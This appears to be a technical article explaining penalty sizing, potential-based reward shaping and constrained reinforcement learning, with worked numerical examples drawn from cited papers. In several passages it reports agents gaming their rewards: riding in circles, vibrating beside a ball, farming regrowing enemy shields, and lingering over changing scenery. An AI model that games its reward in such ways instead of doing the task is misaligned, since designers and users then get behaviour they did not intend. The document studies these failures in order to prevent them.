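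A badly chosen task reward raises the penalty needed to rule out a behaviour. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, using γ = 0.6. If the only reward is 1 point for resting exactly in the target orbit, any penalty above zero is enough. If the satellite instead earns 1 point whenever it is near the right distance, whatever its speed, it can collect reward while speeding past out of control, and the penalty has to be 111. A third reward subtracts points for high speed and thruster use, which lowers the total reward for some safe manoeuvres and raises the necessary penalty to 136. Designers therefore have to recheck the penalty whenever they change the task reward.

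Increasing the discount factor can raise or lower the threshold. In another example, a robot on a shelf loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, up to five seconds away. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 point per second during a one-second fall and then breaks. Rewards t seconds away have a weight of e^(−t/τ), so a larger τ makes the robot more far-sighted. The formula for this case gives a threshold of about 4,400 for τ = 0.1, 4.2 for τ = 1.5 and 5.4 for τ = 10. The threshold is so high at τ = 0.1 because the penalty for breaking has almost no weight when it is a second away. It rises again at τ = 10 because the losses from the long drive across the shelf have more weight.

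Massiani and colleagues conclude from the role of T that designers should penalise the earliest event that makes failure certain, instead of the failure itself. In the car example, the penalty would apply as soon as the car can no longer stop in time. In the earlier calculation with γ = 0.99, cutting the delay from 100 steps to 10 reduced the necessary penalty from 173 to 10.6. However, the designer must be able to recognise the earlier event.

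The theorem applies to the true optimum, which a practical algorithm may not find. When training changes a neural network's value estimate for one state, it also changes the estimates for others, so a penalty can distort the estimated values of safe states. Whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case is an open question.

### Letting the agent work out the penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, consider tasks in which chance plays a part and the agent may be unable to avoid disaster altogether. They therefore ask for something weaker than certainty, a penalty that makes the agent minimise the probability of an unsafe ending. In their set-up there is no discounting, and every episode ends in either a safe or an unsafe state. They call the smallest sufficient penalty the Minmax penalty and give this formula for it:

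penalty = (r_max − r_min) × diameter / controllability

(If the worst ordinary reward is already lower than minus this amount, that reward serves as the penalty instead.) The diameter is the longest expected episode length over all starting states and all policies that eventually reach an ending. Controllability measures, from 0 to 1, how much the choice of policy affects the probability of ending safely. It is 1 if chance plays no part and 0 if the agent's choices make no difference.

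The paper's smallest example has an unsafe ending one step from the start and a safe ending two steps away, and the agent loses 1 point per step. If the unsafe ending has no extra penalty, the agent chooses it because it is closer. The diameter is 2 and the controllability is 1, so the formula gives 2, and any penalty above 2 does make the agent take the longer route. If each move goes wrong with probability 0.4, the controllability falls to 0.2 and the formula gives 10.

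The 2023 paper presented this as the exact threshold. *ROSARL*, a poster on the same project by Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), claimed only upper and lower bounds on the Minmax penalty. It also reported that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently for all large problems.

Their practical method is much simpler. The agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state, and receives the difference between them as a penalty whenever it enters an unsafe state. The penalty is meant to outweigh any gain available elsewhere. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, use the same rule and stress that it adds no settings for the designer to tune. In the 2023 version, though, the penalty can only grow during training, so one very inaccurate estimate could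 leave it permanently too large.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the method on a grid with a patch of lava. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 0.1 per step, and moved at random a quarter of the time. They compared fixed penalties from 0 to 5 with the learned one, averaging over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes each. Small penalties produced policies that ended in the lava, and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty gave a good balance between safety and learning speed. When they made half the moves random, the agent learned a larger penalty but also failed more often, which was inevitable because it started next to the lava.

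They then used a simulated robot that had to reach a series of goals while avoiding obstacles. Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps, and a collision ended it with a reward of −1. A standard learning algorithm kept colliding often, as did two versions designed to respect safety limits, even with the limit set to zero. Over ten runs, the standard algorithm with the learned penalty collided far less but earned somewhat lower returns. The size of the penalty probably explains part of this result, since a loss of 1 point is small if the robot also earns reward for moving towards a goal. The result supports choosing penalties carefully, but it is weaker evidence that this particular rule is the best way to choose them.

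### When every policy carries some risk

No policy can eliminate the risk of a collision when driving in traffic, or of a large loss when trading fully invested. In such tasks, the size of the penalty determines how much extra reward the agent requires to accept a given increase in risk.

Suppose the trading agent receives a penalty of 1,000 if its account falls below the limit of 8,000 dollars. A trade that adds 2 dollars to its expected gain and q to the probability of hitting the limit is worth 2 − 1,000q, ignoring the profits it would lose by stopping early. The agent therefore accepts the trade if q is below 0.2 per cent. A penalty of 10,000 lowers this threshold to 0.02 per cent, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. An infinite penalty doesn't help if every policy carries some risk, because every policy then has an expected return of minus infinity and the agent has no basis for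 choosing between them.

Small risks also add up. An agent that accepts a risk of 0.19 per cent on each of 200 days has about a 32 per cent chance of hitting the limit at some point. This may surprise a designer who expected a penalty of 1,000 to rule out the behaviour, although the agent is only applying the penalty it was given. Researchers have used similar arithmetic to audit the collision penalties in published work on self-driving cars.

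The bound derived above is also weaker when outcomes are random. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch, but do not test, a version in which a safe action may still lead to disaster with probability up to p, while an unsafe one leads to disaster within H steps with probability at least q. Their derivation gives a usable penalty only if qγᴴ is greater than p. With rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99, H = 10 and q = 50 per cent, the one-off penalty has to be about 124 if p is 1 per cent and about 1,050 if p is 40 per cent. Above roughly 45 per cent, no penalty satisfies the condition. The method therefore needs unsafe actions to be clearly more likely than safe ones to lead to disaster. Thomas and colleagues remark that q can't exceed p, which would make the condition impossible to meet, but this seems too pessimistic for tasks where every action is either nearly harmless or very dangerous.

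A designer may also want to permit a certain amount of risk, and a penalty is poorly suited to that. *Safe Value Functions* gives an example in which the best policy within the permitted risk takes a dangerous but profitable action with probability 0.1. With a penalty below 10, the agent always takes the action, and with a penalty above 10, it never does. At 10, every probability from 0 to 1 gives the same return, so maximising return does not favour 0.1 over any other probability.

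Sometimes the risk comes from the learning algorithm. Soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm, adds a bonus for choosing actions at random, and a setting called the temperature controls the bonus's size. The resulting policy gives every action some probability, including fatal ones. If an agent chooses between two actions that differ in value by 10 points, it picks the worse one about 0.005 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 12 per cent of the time at a temperature of 5. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with this randomness, no finite penalty can reproduce the strictly safe policy exactly. But above a finite threshold the most likely action is always safe, so a designer can train with the randomness and then deploy a policy that always takes the most likely action. In the paper's experiments the necessary penalty rose with the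 temperature, so a designer who raises the temperature should check that the penalty is still large enough.

If even a small chance of disaster is unacceptable, the alternative to a penalty is to block the action. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) points out that methods which limit only the expected cost still allow rare catastrophes. Its filter replaces unsafe actions before they take effect, and the paper proves that an agent trained with a perfect filter can eventually do as well as the best safe policy. But somebody first has to build a filter that recognises every unsafe action and leaves all the others alone.

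### What an oversized penalty does to learning

The theory sets no upper limit on the penalty, but it describes only the best policy. An enormous penalty could still make that policy harder for the agent to find.

Suppose a robot gets 50 points for walking across a room and nothing for standing still. If it falls, it gets nothing for walking and loses 1,000 points. If it falls with probability q, its expected return from walking is 50(1 − q) − 1,000q, which is positive only if q is below about 4.8 per cent. A robot that eventually fell once in a thousand attempts would average about 49 points per attempt, so walking is the better policy in the end. But a beginner that falls half the time loses an average of 475 points per attempt and soon learns to stand still, so it stops getting the practice it needs to improve. With a penalty of 60, walking is better than standing still once the robot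 falls less than about 45 per cent of the time. The walker with the large survival bonus got stuck in much the same way, since losing a bonus has the same effect as receiving a penalty.

Even if the agent keeps trying, a large penalty may slow its learning. When Thomas and colleagues fixed the penalty C by hand instead of calculating it, larger values led to fewer violations but slower gains in reward. Large penalties can also cause numerical problems. A 1 per cent error in estimating a value of −1,000 is 10 points, which can easily hide a 2-point difference between a good safe action and a mediocre one.

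A robot may stand still for reasons other than too large a penalty. In their 2025 experiments, Massiani and colleagues trained the one-legged Hopper at different temperatures, with the same penalty of 500 for falling. At higher temperatures, some agents hopped more slowly and others stood still and collected the survival bonus. The temperature caused this change, because standing still lets the robot make more random movements without falling.

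### How clipping cancels a large penalty

Some training programs clip rewards, replacing any reward above 1 with 1 and any reward below −1 with −1. This keeps the numbers in a convenient range for a neural network, but it can make a penalty too small to rule out the behaviour it was calculated to prevent.

In the pit robot example without discounting, the robot loses 1 point per step, and the designer adds a penalty of 100 for falling into the pit, well above the threshold of 35. The total reward on the step when it falls is −101, which clipping changes to −1. The route to the pit therefore has a return of −5, as if there were no penalty. Clipping also reduces the reward on the last step to the goal from 9 to 1, so the route to the goal has a return of −48. The best policy is still to walk into the pit, and increasing the penalty would not change that. With clipping, a scratched bumper and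 a fatal crash also give the same reward of −1 if the penalty for each is more than 1 point.

Dividing every reward by the same number avoids this, because it preserves the ratios between rewards and so leaves the best policy unchanged, but the ordinary rewards may become very small. If a penalty of 173 is scaled down to 1, an ordinary reward of 1 becomes about 0.006.

Spreading the penalty over time can also help. In the example with rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.11 per step fits within the clipping range, and the necessary loss per step stays below 1 for delays of up to 68 steps. This works only if the algorithm counts the losses after the disaster instead of treating the episode's end as worth zero. Thomas and colleagues instead set the value of an unsafe state to −C / (1 − γ) directly in the learning target, so clipping individual rewards doesn't affect it.

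### Raising the penalty during training

A designer can start with a low penalty and raise it as the agent improves. The walking robot could practise with a penalty of 60 until it seldom fell, and the designer could then raise the penalty towards 1,000. By the time the penalty was severe, the robot would be good enough for walking to remain worthwhile. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, and point to established optimisation methods that approach it through repeated adjustments. The learned Minmax penalty also starts low, because the agent's value estimates are close together at first.

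Raising the penalty gradually answers much of the objection to large penalties. The agent will probably have more accidents while the penalty is low, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a public road. Every increase also changes the returns the algorithm predicts, so it has to revise what it has learned, and the old penalties in any stored experience have to be replaced with the new one. The designer still has to decide when the penalty is high enough. Some methods adjust the penalty automatically, raising it while the agent exceeds a set limit on violations and lowering it when the agent stays within the limit.

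## When can extra reward be added without changing the best strategy?

A penalty is meant to change which policy is best, while extra reward for progress is usually meant to help the agent find the best policy sooner without changing which policy that is. Adding reward according to a simple formula keeps the best policy the same in any environment. Many natural-looking bonuses don't follow this formula, and agents have repeatedly learned to collect them instead of doing the task.

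### Bonuses for going in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned reward for riding towards the goal but lost nothing for riding away from it. So it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

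Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, with a bicycle that has to move along a row of positions to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, and every move that doesn't reach it loses 1 point. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move toward the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 point. Without discounting, the bicycle can always increase its return by doing this once more before it heads for the goal.

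A soccer-playing agent from the same decade received extra reward for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. It learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching the ball as often as possible.

The bonus for closing a trading position at a profit, suggested in the first section, has the same flaw. Suppose the bonus is 5 dollars and the agent owns ten shares that have each risen from 100 to 102 dollars. If it sells them and immediately buys them back, it collects the bonus and pays about 2 dollars in fees. Its total reward goes up by about 3 dollars, even though it owns the same ten shares and has about 2 dollars less in its account. The agent also has a reason to hold on to positions that are losing money, since closing them earns no bonus.

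*SMAClite* (2023) describes the reward in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, the set of small battles in which agents once learned to run off the field. At every step, the whole team earns one point for each health or shield point it removes from the enemy, plus 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning the battle. The program then scales these rewards so that the total should lie between 0 and 20.

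Some enemy soldiers, however, have shields that regrow. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to spare these soldiers, wait for their shields to recover and then damage them again. Suppose there are five enemies, each with a combined 150 points of health and shields. Before scaling, the intended maximum reward is 750 for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for winning, or 1,000 in total. Removing 200 points of regrown shield earns as much as winning, and the team can still win afterwards. The designers patched the exploit, although *SMAClite* still warns that regrowth can push the total above 20, the intended maximum after scaling.

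An agent can get caught in a reward loop without going anywhere. Dharna and colleagues also describe an agent that Whidden trained to play the video game Pokémon Red. To encourage exploration, Whidden rewarded the agent whenever the screen looked different enough from those it had already seen. The agent soon left the first room but then stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and characters kept producing new screens. It began to explore the rest of the map once Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new.

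### Paying only for a change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the shaping reward and proved that another form avoids them. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which might express how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to the next state s′, it receives the shaping reward

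F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses it by moving back. In Klassen's example, the designer can give the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. With γ = 1, the agent still earns 2 points in total for a move forward, but it now loses 4 for a move back. It therefore loses 2 points by going forward and back, the same as without shaping.

The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. If the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, its discounted shaping rewards add up to

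[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does the term for every other state between the first and the last. What remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of the final state is zero, the shaped return is the original return minus Φ(s₀). This is true however the episode unfolds, so it is also true on average when outcomes are random. The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because the starting state is fixed before it acts. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. The same result holds in a task that never ends if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because the term γᵀΦ(s_T) then shrinks towards zero as T grows.

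Klassen points out that shaping lowers the value of a state under any policy by exactly Φ(s), so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. The proof doesn't require the potentials to be sensible. A designer could give the highest potential to the position furthest from the goal without changing the best policy, although the agent might take much longer to find it.

The trading agent's reward is an example. Suppose an investor cares only about the account's value at the close of day 200, so the task's own reward is that closing value, with no reward before it. Let the potential be the current account value, set to zero at the end of the episode, with γ = 1. On each ordinary day, the agent then receives the change in the account's value. On the last day, it receives the closing value minus the previous day's value, which is also that day's change. The daily profit used in the first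 section is therefore a shaped version of the closing-value reward, and both lead to the same best policy.

This relies on the discount factor being 1. If the designer sets γ to 0.99 but still uses the plain daily change as the reward, an agent that gains 1,000 dollars on the first day and loses them on the last has a return of about 865, even though the account ends where it began. Multiplying Φ(s′) by γ prevents this, so the guarantee fails without that factor.

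### Why no other form is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary, in the sense that any other shaping reward may change the best policy unless one knows something more about the environment. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless too, but it adds no guidance.)

A simple case without discounting or chance shows why. Suppose an agent can go from A to C directly or by way of B, and the shaping rewards add up to 2 on the direct route and 5 on the detour. In an environment where the direct route is better by 1 point, the shaping makes the detour better by 2. If the total shaping reward between any two states is instead the same on every route, the designer can pick one state as a reference point and define the potential of any other state as the total shaping reward for getting there. The shaping is then potential-based. So a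 shaping reward that isn't potential-based must give different totals on some pair of routes between the same two states, and in some environments that difference could change which route is best.

Other bonuses can be fairly harmless in practice. A reward for touching the ball, for example, would do little damage if the agent could touch it only once. But the designer has to check such a bonus in the particular environment, and again after changing that environment.

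A bonus can also be based on a sensible score but have the wrong form. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares two ways of using the same score to train a walking robot. In direct shaping, the robot receives the score as reward at every step, while in potential-based shaping it receives reward only for improving the score. In Klassen's example, direct shaping would give the bicycle 9 points for every step it waited at the position with a score of 9.

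### Why the potential must be zero at the end

The proof needs Φ(s_T) to be zero because the agent's actions determine where the episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows what can happen otherwise with an agent that has a choice of two exits. Its current state has a potential of 0. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

| | Exit 1 | Exit 2 |
|---|---|---|
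| Task reward | 0 | 100 |
| Potential assigned to the exit | 1,000 | 10 |
| Return if the exit keeps its potential | 990 | 109.9 |
| Return if the exit's potential is set to 0 | 0 | 100 |

The agent should take exit 2. If the exits keep their potentials, it takes exit 1 instead, and it would do so for any discount factor above about 0.1.

Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last move, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the last move takes back the shaping reward the agent received for being in a promising place. Suppose there is a corridor before each of two exits, with potentials of 1,000 and 10, and the shaping stops when the agent leaves the corridor. The first route earns 990 points for entering the corridor and nothing for the task, while the second earns only 9.9 for the corridor and 99 for the task. If the exits have a potential of zero and the shaping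 stays on, the last move on the first route subtracts 1,000 points, or 990 after discounting, and the route's return falls to 0, as it should.

In StarCraft, the potential could be minus the enemies' remaining health and shields. The agents would then lose as much reward when a shield regrew as they gained by damaging it again. If they won, the potential would already be zero because no enemies were left. If they lost, the designer would have to set it to zero, which credits the team for damage it never did. This makes the total shaping reward the same whether the team wins or loses, so only the reward for winning differs between the two outcomes. A designer who prefers a narrow defeat to a heavy one should put that preference into the task's own reward.

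Without discounting, giving all endings the same non-zero potential doesn't change the best strategy, provided every episode ends, because it adds the same amount to every return. With discounting, the amount added depends on when the episode ends. At γ = 0.99, a final potential of 100 adds about 90 points to a 10-step episode and 37 to a 100-step one, so the agent has an extra reason to finish early.

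When several agents learn together, a wrong final potential can make them settle on a bad joint outcome. Grześ gives the example of a game in which two players can reach outcomes worth 10, 9 or −10. No pair of strategies that leads to −10 is stable, because one player can do better by changing its first move. Giving that outcome a large enough potential makes it stable.

### What happens at a time limit

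Grześ recommends setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. This is correct if the learning algorithm counts no reward after the limit. If the algorithm bootstraps at the limit, meaning it adds an estimate of the reward that would have followed, the final state should keep its ordinary potential.

The trading agent from the earlier section earned 19 dollars on day 200, and the next state was worth an estimated 500, which gave a target of 514 with γ = 0.99. Suppose the potentials of the current and the next state are 480 and 490. The shaping reward is 0.99 × 490 − 480 = 5.1. Because shaping lowers every value by the state's potential, the next state is now worth 10 instead of 500. The shaped target is

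19 + 5.1 + 0.99 × 10 = 34

This equals 514 − 480, the original target minus the current potential, as it should. If the designer sets the next state's potential to zero but the algorithm still bootstraps, the target is about −451, which is 485 too low. An agent trained with this error would learn that states near the time limit are very bad, only because the training run stopped there.

If day 200 is a real deadline, the target should be 19 − 480 = −461, which is what a potential of zero gives. The designer therefore has to treat the shaping reward and the future value the same way, stopping both at a termination and continuing both at a truncation. A program may handle the end of the episode correctly in the learning algorithm but incorrectly in the shaping code, because the two are often separate.

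### The same best policy may still be hard to learn

The theorem is about which policy has the highest return, not whether the agent will find it. Shaping is useful only if it affects whether the agent finds that policy.

For algorithms that keep a table of value estimates, adding a potential-based reward has the same effect as starting the estimates at Φ instead of zero, so a good potential is a good first guess at the values. Klassen describes a test problem from 1999 in which an agent crosses a square grid to a goal. The agent loses 1 point per step and moves in the intended direction with a probability of 0.8 and in a random one otherwise. Since each step brings it roughly 0.8 squares closer, reaching the goal from 8 squares away should take about 10 steps, and the potential of that position is −10. In a harder version, the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before going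 to the goal, and the potential depends on how many of these five subgoals remain.

The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. In the earlier example of ten shares with one step remaining, holding was worth 4 dollars on average and selling −1. If that state has a potential of 4, the average shaped reward is 0 for holding and −5 for selling. The agent no longer needs to look ahead, because each action's average shaped reward equals its value minus the best action's value.

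But each reward the agent receives still depends on luck. Holding the shares earns either 16 or −24 dollars after shaping, so the agent needs many attempts to estimate the average well.

Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, tested shaping in a trading game. A broker takes orders from clients, some of whom know more than it does about where the price is heading, and trades on the open market to get rid of the shares it has taken on. Trading fast is expensive, but trading slowly exposes the broker to price changes. Mathematicians had already worked out the best trading speed in every state, so Wong and Campajola could calculate the exact value of each state and use it as the potential. On average, the shaped reward for a decision then depends only on the square of the difference between the chosen speed and the best one.

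Five neural-network policies were trained with shaping and five without, all using the PPO algorithm. Each shaped policy had an unshaped partner with the same initial settings and the same market paths. Each policy trained for four million decisions, in episodes of 5,000. Shaping raised the mean payoff by 1.57, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, and the shaped policy earned more than its partner in only three of the five pairs.

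The exact solution earned about 0.13 in this game, while policies of the same type trained without shaping averaged −5.8 in one of the paper's comparisons and −7.1 in another. Even if the gain of 1.57 were real, it would have closed only about a quarter of the gap. Five pairs are too few to rule out a substantial benefit or harm. The experiment does show that even a perfect potential, which no designer would have in a realistic market, isn't enough to make this algorithm find the known solution reliably.

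Noise in individual rewards probably explains part of this. Shaping increased the standard deviation of the reward per step by about 75 per cent, because each random market movement also changes the potential of the next state. In a separate test without shaping, Wong and Campajola checked whether the network that estimates values correctly ranked two nearby trading speeds. It did so in 51.7 per cent of 120 cases, hardly better than chance.

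In another of their tests, multiplying every reward by 100 lowered the payoff in all five training runs, by 29 on average, even though it can't change which policy is best. Neural-network training is sensitive to the size of the rewards, and shaping often changes that size. If the trading agent's potential is its account value of 10,000 dollars and γ is 0.99, shaping gives it −100 on every day the account doesn't change. The total effect of shaping is the same for all policies, but the daily −100 may obscure a daily profit of 19. Subtracting 10,000 from the potential of every state before the end of the episode removes most of the problem, and the theorem still applies because the result is another potential.

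Wong and Campajola had a little more success when they used the known solution as a starting policy. They kept it fixed, halved the trading cost and trained a network to correct it for the new cost. All five runs improved on the fixed policy but closed only 2.2 per cent of the gap to the new optimum. When the cost stayed the same or rose by half, the network did not reliably improve on the fixed policy.

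### Why shaping can't forbid a profitable strategy

The robot in the earlier example could walk 50 steps to a goal for a return of −40 or fall into a pit for a return of −5. Suppose the designer adds potential-based shaping, with minus the distance to the goal as the potential. The starting potential is −50, so without discounting both returns rise by 50, to 10 for the goal and 45 for the pit. The robot now earns extra reward for each step towards the goal, but its best policy is still to walk into the pit.

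To change that, the designer could give the pit a potential of −100 instead of zero. The robot would then lose 100 more points for falling in, and the goal would become the better choice. But this is a penalty of 100, and it works because it breaks the condition that makes shaping harmless. If the pit were shallow enough to climb out of, the robot would get the 100 points back by climbing out, and the penalty would no longer count against a route through the pit. A penalty for drawdown has the same limit if the agent gets the points back as the account recovers.

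Likewise, if circling was the best policy in CoastRunners, adding a potential based on progress round the track would have left it the best, although it might have led a weak learning algorithm to finish the race instead. To rule out a high-reward behaviour, a designer therefore has to change what the task rewards, make the action unavailable or set a limit that no amount of reward can offset.

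## Can a limit be set as a constraint instead of a price?

The trading agent that lost 1,000 points for falling below its account limit still accepted any trade whose expected gain outweighed the risk, so the designer could control the amount of risk only by guessing how large the penalty should be. A designer can instead state how much risk is acceptable and let the training procedure find the penalty. Some methods raise and lower a penalty weight until the agent keeps to the limit, while others take away part of the agent's future reward whenever it breaks a limit. Both kinds still weigh reward against violations, and many of their known failures come from how they set that trade-off.

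### A budget for costs

A constrained Markov decision process keeps two totals for each episode, a reward and a cost. The cost counts whatever the designer wants to limit, such as collisions, energy use or days spent in a deep drawdown. The agent's problem is to

maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ C

where E means the average over many episodes and C is the cost budget. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, use a standard test of this kind in which a simulated robot collects apples and avoids bombs. Each bomb costs 1 and the budget is 0.1, so the robot may hit one bomb in every ten games on average.

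A limit is often easier to choose than a penalty. An engineer who knows a motor can take 3 newton metres of torque can set that as the limit without deciding how many points of reward a newton metre is worth. The limit also stays the same when the task reward changes, whereas the satellite in *Safe Value Functions* needed a new penalty each time.

### What a fixed weight can't do

A designer can search for a fixed weight λ such that training on r − λc brings the average cost down to C, but this can fail even if the designer knows everything about the task. A fixed weight tends to make the agent adopt a risky behaviour fully or not at all, as in the earlier example from *Safe Value Functions*.

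Suppose an agent has only two policies and a cost budget of 5. The cautious policy earns 0 at a cost of 0, and the bold one earns 10 at a cost of 10. Subtracting λ times the cost from the reward gives the cautious policy a score of 0 and the bold one a score of 10 − 10λ. The agent always chooses the bold policy if λ is below 1 and the cautious one if λ is above 1, and it has no preference if λ is exactly 1. The best way to meet the budget on average is to toss a coin between the two policies at the start of each episode, which earns an average of 5 at an average cost of 5.

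A fixed weight may work if there is a third policy. If that policy earns 7 at a cost of 5, any weight between 0.6 and 1.4 makes it the best of the three. If it earns only 4 at a cost of 5, no weight makes it the best, because the coin toss earns more for the same cost. A fixed weight can therefore make a compromise the best policy only where each extra unit of cost adds less reward than the one before, and the designer still has to find the right range by trial and error.

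### Adjusting the weight during training

The Lagrangian method, named after a standard technique for optimisation under constraints, changes the weight as the agent learns:

1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy and work out their average cost.
2. Update the policy to earn more of r − λc.
3. Replace λ with λ + s × (average cost − C), or with 0 if that is negative. The step size s is a small positive number.
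4. Repeat with the new policy and the new weight.

The weight rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. Mathematically, the method looks for

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of E[Σ rₜ − λ Σ cₜ] + λC

If a policy exceeds the budget, raising λ lowers this expression without limit. If the policy stays within the budget, the expression's minimum is the policy's reward, reached at λ = 0, or at every λ if the policy uses the budget exactly. The best policy under this rule is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that stay within the budget.

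The final weight also tells you how much extra reward one more unit of budget would bring. In the two-policy example the weight is 1, since a budget of 6 would allow an average reward of 6.

### Why the weight overshoots

With a step size of 0.04 and a starting weight of 0.1, the agent in the same example first chooses the bold policy. That policy is 5 over budget, so the weight rises by 0.2 per round until it reaches 1.1. The agent then switches to the cautious policy, which is 5 under budget. The weight drops to 0.9, the agent switches back, and it keeps alternating. Its average cost over many rounds is 5, as required, but the policy that the designer saves at the end is either the bold one or the cautious one.

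A neural network changes more gradually, which makes the swings slower and often wider. When the weight passes 1, the agent starts becoming more cautious, but its cost is still above the budget, so the weight keeps rising. By the time the cost falls to 5, the weight is well above 1, and the agent goes on becoming more cautious than it needs to be. The same then happens in reverse. Sun and colleagues cite violations during training as a known defect of Lagrangian methods. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, attribute the methods' frequent instability to sensitivity to the chosen settings.

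A smaller step size makes the weight fluctuate less, but the agent then spends longer over budget at the start. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed another remedy, borrowed from the controllers that regulate temperature and speed in machinery. They add two terms to the weight, one for how far the cost is currently over budget and one for how fast it is rising. The agent then becomes cautious sooner, and the accumulated part of the weight has less time to build up.

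The designer can also keep the policies from many rounds and draw one at random for each episode. In the example, this amounts to the coin toss, so it meets the budget on average, but half the episodes still have a cost of 10.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a well-known alternative from 2017, makes only small changes to the policy that it predicts will keep the cost within the limit, which should avoid the oscillation. But Sun and colleagues point to a 2019 benchmark in which prediction errors kept CPO from fully meeting the limit, while a simple Lagrangian method met it and still achieved a reasonable return. So designers can often manage the oscillation, and avoiding it creates other problems.

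### Ending the episode at the violation

Sun and colleagues don't use the adjustable weight. In their early-terminated MDP, the episode ends as soon as the accumulated cost exceeds the budget, and the agent receives a final, usually negative reward.

They prove that if the final reward is low enough, the best policy in this new task is also the best policy in the constrained one. A policy that stays within the budget never triggers the ending, so its return doesn't change. A policy that exceeds the budget gets only the reward it had collected so far plus the final reward, and a low enough final reward makes that total lower than the return of the best permitted policy.

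The proof covers only tasks in which an action always has the same result. When chance plays a part, the two problems differ, because the constrained problem limits the average cost while the new task ends every episode that goes over budget. In the coin toss example, the bold policy goes over budget whenever the coin selects it, so with a very low final reward the best policy is the cautious one, which earns 0 instead of 5. If every policy risks a violation, the final reward becomes an ordinary penalty again, with the thresholds described earlier. In the experiments, lower final rewards produced more conservative agents, with slightly lower returns and costs.

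Ending episodes early can greatly reduce exploration, since the agent never has to learn what lies beyond the limit. For simple tasks without randomness, Sun and colleagues derive a bound on the reward lost while learning. If 400 of 1,000 states are off limits, the worst-case loss is at least 1.66 times as large for a method that doesn't use the early endings as for one that does.

On the other hand, an agent whose episodes keep ending near the starting point sees little of its environment. To help it generalise from the little it sees, Sun and colleagues added a small network that summarises the last few steps to TD3, a standard algorithm. They tested the combination in mazes where the agent had to reach a goal within 32 steps without touching lava. The numbers of successes out of ten were:

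| Method | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2 | 2 |
| CPO | 4 | 0 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian weight | 3 | 1 |
| Early termination, TD3 with the extra network | 10 | 8 |

The gap is large, but the winning method also has the extra network and, unlike CPO and PPO, reuses old experience. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of the improvement came from the endings.

Three further tasks allowed some cost in each episode. In one, a simulated car had to reach goals while incurring at most 50 units. Sun and colleagues instead ended the episode at the first unit of cost. In the car task, this earned more reward at a lower cost than a version that kept the allowance and included the agent's remaining budget and time in the state. A stricter limit can't raise the best possible return, so the strict version was presumably easier to learn.

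Ending the episode at the first violation can also make a task impossible. In a counterexample from the same paper, the agent starts inside a ring of forbidden ground and has a budget for one crossing. If the episode ends as soon as the agent touches the ring, the agent never learns what to do outside it.

### A chance of termination that grows with the violation

The more limits a robot has, the harder it is for it to start learning under this rule. Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot with 12 joints, under more than 60 limits on quantities such as torque, joint speed and contact force. A robot that hasn't yet learned to walk breaks at least one of them almost all the time. When they ended the reward at the first violation, the robot learned nothing and its final reward was zero. They suggest that the robot had no information about which movements were better,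 and no reason to return within a limit after breaking it.

Their method, Constraints as Terminations (CaT), replaces the abrupt ending with a probability that depends on the size of the violation:

δ = max over all limits i of pᵢ × min(vᵢ / mᵢ, 1)

Here vᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, or zero if it doesn't. The scale mᵢ is a moving average of the largest violation of that limit in each recent batch of training data, and pᵢ is the highest termination probability that the limit can cause. At each step, the algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ. The simulated robot keeps moving, so the termination exists only in the calculation of the return.

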